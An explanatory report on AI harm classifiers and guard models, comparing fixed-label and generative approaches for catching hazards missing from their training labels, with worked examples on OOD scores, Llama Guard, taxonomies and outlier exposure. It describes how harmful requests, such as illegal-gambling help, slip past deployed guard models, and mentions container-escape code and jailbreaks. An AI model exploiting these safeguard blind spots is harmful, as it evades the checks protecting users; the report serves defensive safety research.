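# Detecting unforeseen kinds of harmful input: fixed-label classifiers and generative models compared

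## What harm classifiers do and what counts as a novel input

A harm classifier is a program that labels a piece of text, for example as "safe" or "hate". Social networks run them on posts and comments. Chatbot companies run them on users' messages and on the chatbot's replies before it sends them. When a separate model does this job for an AI system, engineers call it a guard model. Depending on the label, the service blocks the text, passes it to a human reviewer, or does nothing.

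Developers usually build a harm classifier by listing the hazards that matter, collecting texts that people or another model have labeled with those hazards, and training a neural network to reproduce the labels. The result is a closed-set classifier, which can output only labels fixed at training time.

A classifier whose only labels are safe, violence, hate, sexual and self-harm has no correct label for a polite request for help running an illegal gambling site. The user might ask how to take deposits, or how to get the site back online after a regulator blocks it. The request contains no threats, slurs, sexual content or mention of self-injury, so none of the four harm labels fits, and "safe" is wrong. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes real gambling requests that got past a guard model in commercial use.

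In this report, a "novel hazard" is a kind of harm absent from a classifier's training labels. Gambling is an old harm, but it is novel to this classifier because none of its training labels cover it. The same request would be routine for a classifier trained with a gambling label.

### The lists and how they grow

A list of hazard categories is usually called a taxonomy, and many developers share one from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) sets out a first version with 13 categories. The MLCommons group spent ten weeks on it, reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and interviewed 12 experts from civil society. The group had tests ready for only seven of the categories, and it warned that the list was not comprehensive and would need frequent updating.

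*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents version 1.0, which has 12 categories because elections moved from their own category into specialised advice.

| Group | What puts a hazard in it | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | It can lead to bodily harm to the user or the public | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
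| Nonphysical | Bodily harm is unlikely, but crime or other harm to people or society may follow | Nonviolent crimes; intellectual property; defamation; hate; privacy |
| Contextual | It is harmful in some applications and harmless in others, so an operator may leave it out | Sexual content; specialised advice (election, financial, health, legal) |

In this vocabulary, a hazard is a potential source of harm, while risk combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. A "nonviolent crimes" label therefore means that a text could help with a crime. It does not measure how likely anyone is to get hurt.

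Unlike the five labels above, this taxonomy leaves doubt about whether it covers the gambling request. The nonviolent crimes category covers text that enables, encourages or endorses offences "such as" fraud, theft, drug-making, illegal gun manufacture and hacking. Gambling is not among the examples, but "such as" leaves room for it. A human annotator could decide either way, particularly since one of the 2024 criteria for including a hazard was wide international agreement that the activity is illegal, and many countries license casinos. For a classifier trained on this taxonomy, the training examples probably matter more than the category's wording. If every training text under "nonviolent crimes" concerned fraud or theft, the classifier would have seen no examples of gambling there, even if the definition covered it.

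Meta has added a harm category to Llama Guard, its family of guard models. The *Llama Guard 3 8B* model card lists the 13 categories of the 2024 taxonomy and a new one, code interpreter abuse, which covers attempts to misuse the tool a chatbot uses to run code, for instance by breaking out of the container, the sealed environment where the code runs. The category had little point before chatbots could run code. On Meta's internal test for this hazard, the preceding model, Llama Guard 2, wrongly flagged 67% of the harmless cases. Llama Guard 3, which was trained on data for the new category, wrongly flagged 12.5%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful cases caught), rose from 0.683 to 0.885. Other changes between the two versions may account for part of the gain. Even so, the older model's false alarms show that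 an unfamiliar hazard can lead a classifier to block harmless text as well as miss attacks.

Coverage varies even within one generation of Llama Guard. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page recommends the 8-billion-parameter model for detecting code interpreter abuse because Meta did not optimise the 1-billion-parameter model for it. NVIDIA's notes on the later Llama Guard 4 still describe this category as an addition to the MLCommons taxonomy. The MLCommons list remains at 12 categories, and MLCommons kept it unchanged for a later benchmark on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safeguards.

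Developers also shorten lists of harm categories. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) merged the 12 MLCommons categories into seven, partly because some had too few public examples to train on. They left out code interpreter abuse because their system doesn't run code, and added leaks of confidential company information, which they didn't find in any public standard.

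### Discriminative and generative classifiers

A discriminative classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of each label y given the text x. In the five-label case, it outputs five probabilities that sum to 1 and chooses the label with the highest. The classifiers of da Cruz Filho and colleagues instead output seven separate scores between 0 and 1, and label a text "safe" by default when none of the scores exceeds 0.5.

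A generative classifier learns p(x | y) instead: how probable this exact text is among texts with a given label. It needs one more ingredient, the prior p(y), which is the share of texts that carry each label. Bayes' rule combines them:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x)

Here p(x) is the sum of p(x | y) · p(y) over all labels. Since p(x) is the same for every label, the classifier can pick the label with the largest p(x | y) · p(y).

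Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built one for text out of a language model. Such a model predicts text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the probability of a whole text is a product of token probabilities and its logarithm is a sum:

log p(x | y) = log p(x₁ | y) + log p(x₂ | x₁, y) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁, y)

One kind of generative classifier is trained on texts that each start with a marker for the correct label. To classify a new text, it is run through the model once per label, each time with a different marker in front. The predicted label is the one whose marker makes the text most probable.

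The label probabilities that Bayes' rule produces do not reflect how unusual a text is overall. Suppose there are only two labels, 95% of texts are safe, and a message has probability 2 × 10⁻³⁰ among safe texts and 10 × 10⁻³⁰ among violent ones. Multiplying by the priors gives 1.9 × 10⁻³⁰ for safe and 0.5 × 10⁻³⁰ for violence, so the probability of "safe" is 1.9 / 2.4, or about 79%. If the message were ten thousand times less probable under both labels, as a very strangely worded one might be, the answer would still be 79%, because dividing by p(x), the overall probability of the text, cancels the change. Generative classifiers compute p(x) as a by-product, while discriminative ones do not, and this is much of the reason for hoping that generative methods might catch novel hazards.

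People use "generative" for three different things. A classifier that models p(x | y) is generative in the statistical sense just described. A model of p(x), all text regardless of label, is generative too. An ordinary language model is one, and on its own it gives a probability for a text but no label. People also use the word for language models that write out a verdict. Llama Guard 3 writes "safe" or "unsafe", with the codes of any violated categories, and Meta uses the probability of the first token as the score for "unsafe". That score estimates p(y | x), and the probability of the user's message is never computed. A guard model of this sort is therefore a discriminative classifier, even though it generates text. The same is true of what da Cruz Filho and colleagues call their generative student, a small language model whose written verdict they decode into the same seven values that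 their other classifiers produce. Evidence that p(x | y) classifiers cope better with changed data is not evidence about these guard models.

### Unusual, unlisted, harmful

Discussions of novel inputs often conflate three questions: whether the input is unusual compared with the training data, whether it belongs to a category missing from the list, and whether it is harmful. For the five-label classifier, the answers can differ from one another as follows, where "unusual" means unusual in wording or form.

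| Input | Unusual? | Unlisted? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about how banks can detect illegal flows of money | No | No (safe) | No |
| A speech by a Roman fire chief asking bathers to leave a burning bathhouse in good order | Yes | No (safe) | No |
| A plain threat to beat someone up | No | No (violence) | Yes |
| A request in classical Chinese for a way to make an explosive | Yes | No (violence, read broadly) | Yes |
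| The polite request for help with an illegal gambling site | No | Yes | Yes |
| Code meant to break out of the container in which a chatbot runs programs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bank, fire chief and explosive inputs follow examples that Ming and colleagues published. A detector that looks for odd wording would flag the fire chief input and miss the gambling site one, and both results would be wrong. Ming and colleagues note that requests like the gambling one look ordinary on the surface but can still be far from the training data in meaning. Whether such an input counts as unusual depends on what the detector measures.

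If "safe" covers everything harmless, any unlisted input must be harmful, so the table has no row for inputs that are both unlisted and harmless. But a detector works from training examples, not from that definition. A sudden wave of harmless questions about a newly released game can look like a new category, just as gambling does, and someone still has to judge whether it is dangerous.

Even whether an input is unusual is hard to tell from a classifier. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the popular detectors measure something else. Some treat a classifier's uncertainty as a sign that an input comes from outside the training distribution, but a familiar kind of message that falls between hate and violence can also split the probabilities evenly. Others measure how far the input's features (the classifier's internal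 numerical description of it) are from those of the training data, which is not the same as whether the input comes from a different distribution. The paper also finds different limitations in generative models and other estimates of p(x), so its criticism of classifiers does not show that generative models are better.

### Kinds of shift

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source or population than the training data. Researchers distinguish two ways this can happen. In semantic shift, new classes appear, as when gambling requests reach the five-label classifier. In covariate shift, known classes appear in a new form, as when someone rewrites a threat in classical Chinese.

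Li and colleagues' study of generative classifiers deals with the familiar-class problem. One test uses tissue images from three hospitals for training and from a fourth for testing. Another uses photographs of faces labelled blond or not blond. Very few of the men in the data are blond, so a model can do well by using sex as a clue to hair colour. Such a clue is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. In a harm classifier, a shortcut might be a swear word that happens to appear mostly in the hateful examples.

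Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. In the formal setup of *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021), a system is trained on a set of known classes C and tested on inputs from both C and a set of unseen classes U. For each input, it returns the usual probabilities over the known classes, p(y | x, y ∈ C), and a score for whether the input belongs to any known class, S(y ∈ C | x). The paper reserves the term "open-set recognition" for semantic novelty, while OOD detection covers every form of shift. An ideal open-set system would label the threat in classical Chinese as violence and reject the gambling request, whereas a general OOD detector ought to flag both.

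The distance between the new class and the known ones matters too. Researchers call new inputs near OOD when they resemble known classes and far OOD when they do not. Vaze and colleagues built both kinds for image models trained on 1,000 categories. They chose 1,000 other categories closer in meaning to the training ones for a "Hard" set, and 1,000 more distant ones for an "Easy" set. For harm classifiers, it also matters which known class the new one is near. A request for help stalking someone is close to violence, and may well be blocked under the wrong label. The gambling request is close to ordinary business correspondence, so the nearest label is "safe".

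### Scoring a detector

Detectors give each input a score, and the system flags inputs that score above a threshold chosen by an operator. Two measures are commonly used to evaluate these scores. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random safe one. It does not depend on a threshold, and a value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, while 1 is perfect. FPR@95 is the share of safe inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful ones, so lower is better.

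Suppose a detector scores ten messages for harmfulness. The five harmful messages score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.30, with the gambling request at 0.30. The five safe ones score 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Pairing each harmful message with each safe one gives 25 pairs. The harmful message scores higher in all 20 pairs that include one of the top four harmful messages, and in three of the five that include the gambling request. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the harmful message scores higher, which is 23/25, or 0.92.

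FPR@95 requires catching at least 95% of harmful messages. Four of the five is only 80%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.30 to include the gambling request. That also flags the safe messages at 0.60 and 0.40, and the FPR@95 is 40%. An operator who blocked 40% of harmless messages would not keep many users, even though the AUROC is 0.92. At a threshold of 0.5, the system flags four harmful messages and one safe one but misses the gambling request, which makes precision, recall and F1 all 0.80.

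Without the gambling request, the AUROC would be 1 and the FPR@95 would be zero, so this detector could get a perfect result on a test set made up only of listed hazards.

The choice of positives matters just as much. If the aim is to find unlisted hazards rather than harmful text in general, the gambling request is the only positive among the ten messages. It outscores only three of the other nine, so the AUROC falls to 3/9, about 0.33, even though the scores are unchanged. This is worse than guessing.

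## How a classifier with fixed labels scores a hazard it has never seen

Most of a neural classifier's layers turn a text into a long list of numbers, called features. The last layer turns the features into one score per label, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. What happens to the gambling request depends on how the system converts the logits into a decision.

### The gambling request in two kinds of output layer

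The usual conversion is the softmax, which takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the total:

p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Here f_y(x) is the logit for label y. Suppose the gambling request gets a logit of 5 for safe, 0 for violence, and −1 each for hate, sexual and self-harm. The exponentials are 148.4, 1, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.37, which add up to 150.5. The probability of "safe" is 148.4 / 150.5, or 98.6%.

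The five probabilities add up to 100% even for a text that fits none of the labels. *Unseen Class Discovery in Open-world Classification* (2018) gives this as the reason a softmax layer cannot reject an input. Ideally, a text from outside the list would get 20% for each label, but Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) point out in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* that real networks don't behave this way. The gambling request reads like ordinary business correspondence, so its logit for "safe" would probably be high.

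Other classifiers have a separate yes/no output, or head, for each label. Each head puts its own logit, f, through a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−f)). The scores need not sum to 1, so the classifier can reject an input when all of them are low. *DOC* (2017), which sorts documents by topic, trains each head with its own topic's documents as positive examples and all the others as negative ones. It rejects a document as belonging to no known topic if every head scores below its threshold. DOC sets a separate threshold for each topic, well above 0.5.

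A harm classifier with four hazard heads might score the gambling request at 0.05 for violence and 0.01 for each of the other three hazards. It treats these low scores as a sign that the message is safe, because almost every harmless message also scores low on all four. Open-set methods for topics or photographs treat low scores on every known label as a sign of something new, but if 95% of messages are safe, an operator who rejected every message with four low scores would reject nearly all traffic.

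Adding a fifth head for "safe" could in principle distinguish a novel hazard from safe text, since the hazard could score low on all five heads, but the new head would probably give the gambling request a high score. It would be trained with safe texts as positives and the four listed hazards as negatives, and these groups differ mainly in that the safe texts contain no violence, hate, sexual content or self-harm. The gambling request contains none of these either.

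### When a new hazard resembles the old ones

A fixed-label classifier can catch a novel hazard if it resembles harms in the training data closely enough. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, tested this with a small guard model that labels prompts only as safe or unsafe. They trained one version on all of WildGuardMix, a public set of labelled prompts, and another on the same set with every example of four randomly chosen topics removed. They compared the two versions' F1 scores on those topics.

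| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 with the topic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the model learned general signs of unsafe requests, not just the vocabulary of each topic. The violence and fraud results support this conclusion, since a model that had only memorised topic words should have done much worse. The disinformation result is weaker evidence, because the training data still included a separate WildGuardMix category for misinformation that causes material harm.

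Copyright is the closest match to the gambling case, since a request for the full text of a novel reads like any other request for text. WildGuardMix assigns risk topics only to unsafe prompts, so the copyright test prompts may all be unsafe. In that case, precision would automatically be 100%, and the drop in F1 would mean the model caught about 45% of them instead of 77%. The comparison doesn't include a false-alarm rate for the version with topics removed, so part of that version's success could come from flagging more prompts overall.

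The experiment also shows why a single "unsafe" label can be more useful for novel hazards than a list of narrow ones. A classifier with that one label can flag a violent request even if "violence" was never a label in its training, whereas a classifier with four hazard heads flags the request only if it scores high on one particular hazard.

### Scores for unfamiliar input

Instead of relying on the label, an operator can use the logits to estimate how unfamiliar an input is. Three scores are common, and all of them work with an existing classifier without retraining:

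- Maximum softmax probability: max_y p(y | x). A low value suggests an unfamiliar input.
- Maximum logit: max_y f_y(x). A low value suggests an unfamiliar input.
- Energy: E(x) = −T · log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x) / T). A high value suggests an unfamiliar input. T is a constant called the temperature, usually set to 1.

With T = 1, the negative energy is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, so it is also called the log-sum-exp. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, while the other two scores also depend on the logits' overall level. The table shows this for three messages with invented logits, listed in the order safe, violence, hate, sexual, self-harm.

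| Message | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about how banks detect illegal flows of money | (6, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.986 | 6 | 6.01 |
| Gambling request | (5, 0, −1, −1, −1) | 0.986 | 5 | 5.01 |
| Roman fire chief's speech | (1, −4, −5, −5, −5) | 0.986 | 1 | 1.01 |

The softmax gives all three messages the same confidence because their logits differ only by a constant. The energy score clearly separates the fire chief's speech from the bank question but puts the gambling request close to the bank question. With a threshold of 3, the system would flag the harmless speech and pass the harmful request.

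Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show how the scores are related:

log max_y p(y | x) = E(x) + max_y f_y(x)

For the bank question, adding the energy, −6.014, to the maximum logit, 6, gives −0.014, which is the logarithm of the softmax score, 0.986. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high maximum logit, so the two terms partly cancel. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the softmax score a poor detector of unfamiliar inputs.

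Each training step on a text labelled "safe" raises the safe logit and lowers the others by the same total amount. Five logits that all start at 0 have a log-sum-exp of 1.61. If training moves them to (4, −1, −1, −1, −1), the log-sum-exp rises to 4.03, because the largest logit dominates the sum. A higher log-sum-exp means lower energy, so texts like those in the training data should end up with low energy. This is only a tendency, because the training loss does not directly fix the level that the energy score measures. Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but leaves the softmax probabilities, and so the loss, unchanged.

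Liu and colleagues tested the scores on an image classifier with ten classes, including animals and vehicles, using six sets of unfamiliar images. One familiar photo and one picture of a house number had nearly the same softmax confidence, 1.0 and 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the softmax score wrongly accepted an average of 51% of unfamiliar images and the energy score 33%. Out-of-distribution researchers call this share FPR95, which is different from the FPR@95 defined earlier. The energy score raised average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets.

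Energy has no such consistent advantage on text. In their critique of out-of-distribution detectors, Li and colleagues used a language model that labels one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. It was right 96% of the time on familiar data. On pairs drawn from image captions, the softmax and energy scores both wrongly accepted about 95%. This error is less serious than it looks, because the same three labels apply to those pairs and a model that accepts them may also classify them correctly. Question-and-answer pairs from Wikipedia pose a different task, and softmax wrongly accepted 83% of them and energy 88%.

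Harm classifiers are even more likely to be highly confident on unfamiliar text. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to label online comments as toxic or not, then gave it school maths problems. The softmax score wrongly accepted 100% of them as familiar, and the energy score 96%. The AUROC of the softmax score was 0.41, worse than guessing, so the model was typically more confident about maths problems than about comments. That confidence is reasonable, since a maths problem is obviously not toxic, but it doesn't measure whether the model has seen anything similar before.

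### Evidence that better classifiers are better detectors

There is a good case for improving the closed-set classifier. Vaze and colleagues investigated whether networks that are more accurate on known classes are also better at detecting unseen ones. A very accurate network might be worse at this because it could have fitted its features too closely to the known classes.

Researchers trained a small image network on some of the classes in several standard datasets and held back the rest as unseen classes. For handwritten digits, the network learned six classes and the other four were unseen. In the hardest setup, it learned 20 classes and was tested on 180 unseen ones. They repeated each setup with five different splits and compared the maximum softmax probability with two versions of a specialised method. The specialised method learns a point in feature space for each class that represents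 everything outside that class, and one version also generates confusing examples during training. Across methods and datasets, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting unseen ones was 0.95.

Vaze and colleagues explain the result through calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, rewards accurate probabilities, and a network that minimised it with unlimited data would be perfectly calibrated. Networks with lower test error should be closer to this ideal, so their low-confidence predictions should be the most likely to be wrong. Any prediction about an unseen class is wrong, so these networks should tend to make such predictions with low confidence.

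The last step of the argument is weak because calibration describes average accuracy over inputs like the ones in the training data. A harm classifier could be perfectly calibrated on messages that fit its five labels and still assign 98.6% probability to "safe" for every gambling request, because that average includes no gambling requests. The theory makes the correlation plausible, but the main evidence for it is experimental.

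The correlation between accuracy and detection of unseen classes was weaker on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, where the researchers compared networks of very different designs. It was 0.88 on the hard set of unseen classes and 0.63 on the easy set. Within a single family of networks, ResNet, it was 0.99 and 1.00. The vision transformer (ViT) detected unseen classes better than expected from its accuracy, but its developers had first trained it on a larger collection that included some of the "unseen" categories.

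Later work partly supports this. Li and colleagues compared 54 image models and found a roughly linear relationship between accuracy and the ability to recognise unseen objects up to about 75% accuracy, above which pre-training data mattered more. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) found the relationship in classifiers that match images to text, but not in object detectors, where the most accurate model was the worst at recognising unseen objects.

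Vaze and colleagues also improved the ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied versions of the training images and softened labels, and scored novelty with the maximum logit. This classifier beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. When they improved the strongest specialised method in the same way, it was barely better than this classifier.

We should not expect the 0.95 figure to carry over to harm classifiers. Vaze and colleagues' known classes were things like trucks and the digit 7, and an image from an unseen class belonged to none of them. "Safe" is a much broader class that in practice includes everything outside the listed hazards. The gambling request contains no violence, hate, sexual content or self-harm, so better training could make a classifier more certain that it is safe. The value of richer features probably does carry over, including features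 learned before training on the labels. The gambling request may be easier to separate from safe text if the underlying language model was trained on a lot of text about gambling.

### What training on labels leaves out

Li and colleagues accept that some of these detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks. They object that a classifier's logits and features reflect what is needed to choose among the known labels, and that training does not require the classifier to keep the information that would identify an unknown one.

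One team's experiments on logits found that a classifier can be uncertain about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Some ImageNet photos show several labelled objects, so a classifier is often unsure which label to give. Using uncertainty to separate these familiar photos from photos of new classes gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. The team also trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks and showed it dogs. It labelled many of them trucks with the same confidence it had for real trucks. Across 14 larger models and three sets of unfamiliar images, a detector using the maximum softmax probability wrongly accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar images.

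One response is to ignore the logits and look at the features. The best-known method uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from a group while allowing for how widely the group spreads in each direction. For the five-label classifier, it works like this:

1. Run the training texts through the classifier and record their features from the layer just before the logits.
2. Average the features of the texts under each label to get five centres, μ_c.
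3. Calculate how the features vary around their own label's centre, and how they vary together. This gives a covariance matrix, Σ, which all five labels share.
4. For a new text with features e(x), calculate the squared distance to each centre: d_c² = (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ.
5. Take the smallest of the five distances, and flag the text if it is above a threshold.

Suppose texts have only two features, which vary independently. Safe texts have a standard deviation of 2 on the first feature and 0.5 on the second. A text 2 units from the safe centre along the first feature has a squared distance of (2/2)² = 1, which is unremarkable. A text 2 units away along the second feature has a squared distance of (2/0.5)² = 16. By straight-line distance, the two texts would be equally unusual.

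*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes other detectors that measure an input's distance to the k-th nearest training example or its similarity to each class centre. All of them depend on the input's features differing from those of the training data.

Li and colleagues tested whether a classifier's features distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of unfamiliar images, and for each combination trained a linear classifier to separate familiar features from unfamiliar ones. Real detectors can't be trained this way, because nobody has examples of the unknown inputs in advance. The researchers called this classifier an oracle and used it to estimate the best result any method could get from those features. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly.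 With features from a much larger model, pre-trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was still more than 0.05 below 1. The oracle can only draw a straight boundary, so a more flexible classifier might do somewhat better, but no detector using these features can recover a difference they don't contain.

The team also found that detectors make poor use of the differences between familiar and unfamiliar images. They used the unfamiliar images to find the directions in feature space that best distinguished them, then calculated the Mahalanobis distance in those directions alone. This improved AUROC by an average of more than 10 percentage points. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on the others, so an operator who does not know which hazard is coming cannot know which directions to keep.

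Li and colleagues trained a network on photos of airplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of test images correctly, but when they used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The features that distinguish a cat from an airplane or a truck do not distinguish it from a dog, so the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'.

Text classifiers should have the same problem in principle, because a classifier can tell safe messages from four listed hazards without a feature that separates an illegal gambling business from a legal bakery. The 0.537 figure should not carry over, though, because the airplane, cat and truck network is a deliberately small example, while guard models usually start from language models pre-trained on huge amounts of text, which may already represent gambling quite well. Fine-tuning on harm labels can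 then erode that advantage. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) describes this effect of fine-tuning.

Combining features and logits does not solve this, since the logits are calculated from the features. Li and colleagues found that scores combining the two helped on some image sets but not on others. Another approach is to train several versions of a classifier and flag inputs on which they disagree. Their disagreement reflects how much the training data leaves undecided, and it shrinks as developers add examples of the known labels. Adding a million safe, violent and hateful messages would make the versions agree more on gambling requests too, even if none of the new messages involved gambling.

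### Training with examples of the unknown

If ordinary training leaves out the information a classifier needs to spot a new hazard, developers can try to supply it. The most direct way is to add an "unknown" label and train the classifier to apply it to texts that fit none of the other labels.

Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, plus an "unknown" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in the unknown class, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern at a larger scale in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*. They divided ImageNet classes into known ones, "negative" ones used as examples of the unknown during training, and new ones that appeared only in the test. Most methods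 did well on the negative classes and poorly on the new ones, especially when these resembled the known classes.

In harm detection, it is hard to decide what belongs in the "unknown" class. The "safe" label already covers everything harmless, so the class can contain only unlisted hazards, and developers who have enough examples of a hazard to train on could add it to the list instead. An "unknown" class made up of gambling, counterfeiting and stalking requests is in effect a combined label for those three hazards. It may also catch ticket fraud, which is close to counterfeiting, but there is little reason to expect it to catch a hazard that resembles none of the three.

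Outlier exposure, introduced by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, doesn't need an extra label. It trains the classifier to be uncertain about a separate collection of unrelated examples. The training loss has two parts:

L = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α · E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)]

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, the first average is over ordinary labelled examples, and the second is over the outliers x′. The target u gives every label the same probability (20% each for the five-label classifier), and α sets how much the outliers count. Hendrycks and colleagues found large improvements on text and images, including for kinds of outlier that were not in the training collection.

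Liu and colleagues adapted outlier exposure to the energy score. Their loss penalises familiar images whose energy is too high and outliers whose energy is too low, which creates an energy gap between the two groups. On the ten-class image test, the energy score alone had wrongly accepted 33% of unfamiliar images. The figure was 8.5% for the softmax score with outlier exposure and 3.3% for the energy version of the training. The outliers came from a collection of 80 million small web images, which is far more varied than what most developers could find for unlisted harms.

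Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure helped their image classifier spot most kinds of new class, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from the photos used as outliers. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on known classes that appeared in a new form. A harm classifier trained this way might flag a request in classical Chinese for an explosive as unusual, but give it a lower score for violence.

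It is also unclear how a harm classifier should act on uniform scores. If each of the five labels gets 20%, the four hazard labels add up to 80%, and a system that blocks based on the total would block every outlier, including a harmless speech by a fire chief. If the classifier instead has a separate yes/no head for each hazard, and training pushes all of them down for outliers, it will let them all through as safe. Uncertainty about the hazard only helps if the operator handles uncertain inputs separately, such as by sending them to human review.

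Abbas and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3 70B, write outliers so that they would not have to collect them. They trained a detector to label text as harmful, harmless or out-of-distribution. In one set of tests, the familiar data were harmless examples and examples of "non-violent unethical behaviour" from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and chatbot answers labelled by type of harm. The unfamiliar data included maths and programming problems, as well as other BeaverTails harm categories, which make this a direct test of unlisted hazards. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar texts that each method wrongly accepted as familiar when it accepted 95% of familiar ones.

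| Unfamiliar texts | Maximum softmax | Energy | Trained on synthetic outliers | Trained on real examples of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 91.4 | 47.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Programming problems | 98.6 | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sexual content; drugs and weapons | 89.7 | 92.5 | 55.8 | 22.0 |
| Discrimination; hate speech | 93.4 | 92.9 | 66.4 | 50.6 |

Synthetic outliers solved the easy problem completely. On the unlisted harms, they did much better than the scores, but the detector still accepted more than half of those texts as familiar. Even after training on real examples of the same harms, it missed half of the discrimination and hate speech, which suggests that the categories overlap heavily. The test measures only whether the detector detects that a category is new, so it may still label an accepted text harmful.

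The synthetic texts were also a limited test of how a detector handles unforeseen inputs, because Abbas and colleagues generated separate sets for the different kinds of unfamiliar data. The maths-like outliers, for example, came from prompts designed with maths in mind. A detector trained on synthetic outliers resembling hate speech and maths problems also caught every programming problem in the test. But programming problems are similar to maths problems, and the researchers still had to choose to generate maths-like texts.

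The extra label also lowered accuracy on the original task, from 83.5% to 68.9% on the test with sexual content, drugs and weapons. In another experiment, Abbas and colleagues avoided this by leaving the original classifier unchanged and training a second model only to detect unfamiliar text. With toxic comments as the known data and film reviews as the unfamiliar data, the second model wrongly accepted 8% of the reviews, compared with 10% for the three-label version, and the original classifier kept its accuracy.

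A different strategy is to make the list of hazards so detailed that less is left off it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a family of guard models from the company Astroware AI, starts from a written "constitution" of 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. Of these policies, 29 describe harms and 17 describe ordinary harmless use. Language models then write the training examples for each subcategory, and every harmful subcategory gets a harmless counterpart with the same topic and similar vocabulary. For arson, that might be a question about how investigators detect accelerants. The result is about 1.26 million training and test records. (Its developers call the models generative classifiers, but like Llama Guard 3 they are discriminative in the statistical sense.)

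Detailed subcategories make the examples more varied. If a developer asks a language model for "non-violent crime", it may keep writing about the same few kinds of fraud, while a subcategory for each offence makes it cover more kinds of crime. The smaller HaloGuard model, with only 0.8 billion parameters, has an average F1 of 90.9 on seven public safety benchmarks. But these benchmarks mostly contain well-known harms, so the score is weak evidence of how the model handles hazards missing from the constitution.

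The developers fix the constitution before generating any data, and they acknowledge that its level of detail limits its coverage. None of the 29 harm policies is named after gambling, so the request would fall under "non-violent illegal conduct" or the catch-all policy, "general". Whether the model had seen similar examples would depend on which subcategories the developers wrote. A detailed list is much more likely to include illegal gambling than a list of four hazards, because gambling is an old and familiar crime. It helps less with hazards like code interpreter abuse, which nobody could have described in detail before chatbots could run code.

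HaloGuard's harmless examples may make it harder for the model to catch hazards its developers did not foresee. One purpose of the 17 harmless policies is to stop the model from classifying unfamiliar or complex prompts as unsafe, which would annoy users and block legitimate work. Most unfamiliar prompts are harmless, so this training is right for most of them. But a model that learns this loses one of the few signals that might have led it to flag an unforeseen hazard.

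## Classifiers that model the text of each class

A discriminative classifier can ignore anything in a text that doesn't help it choose between its labels, but a generative classifier has to predict every word of its training texts, including details unrelated to the label. There is good evidence that this helps when a label has few examples, and some evidence that it helps with groups that are rare in the training data. It is much less clear whether it helps with novel hazards.

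### From text to verdict

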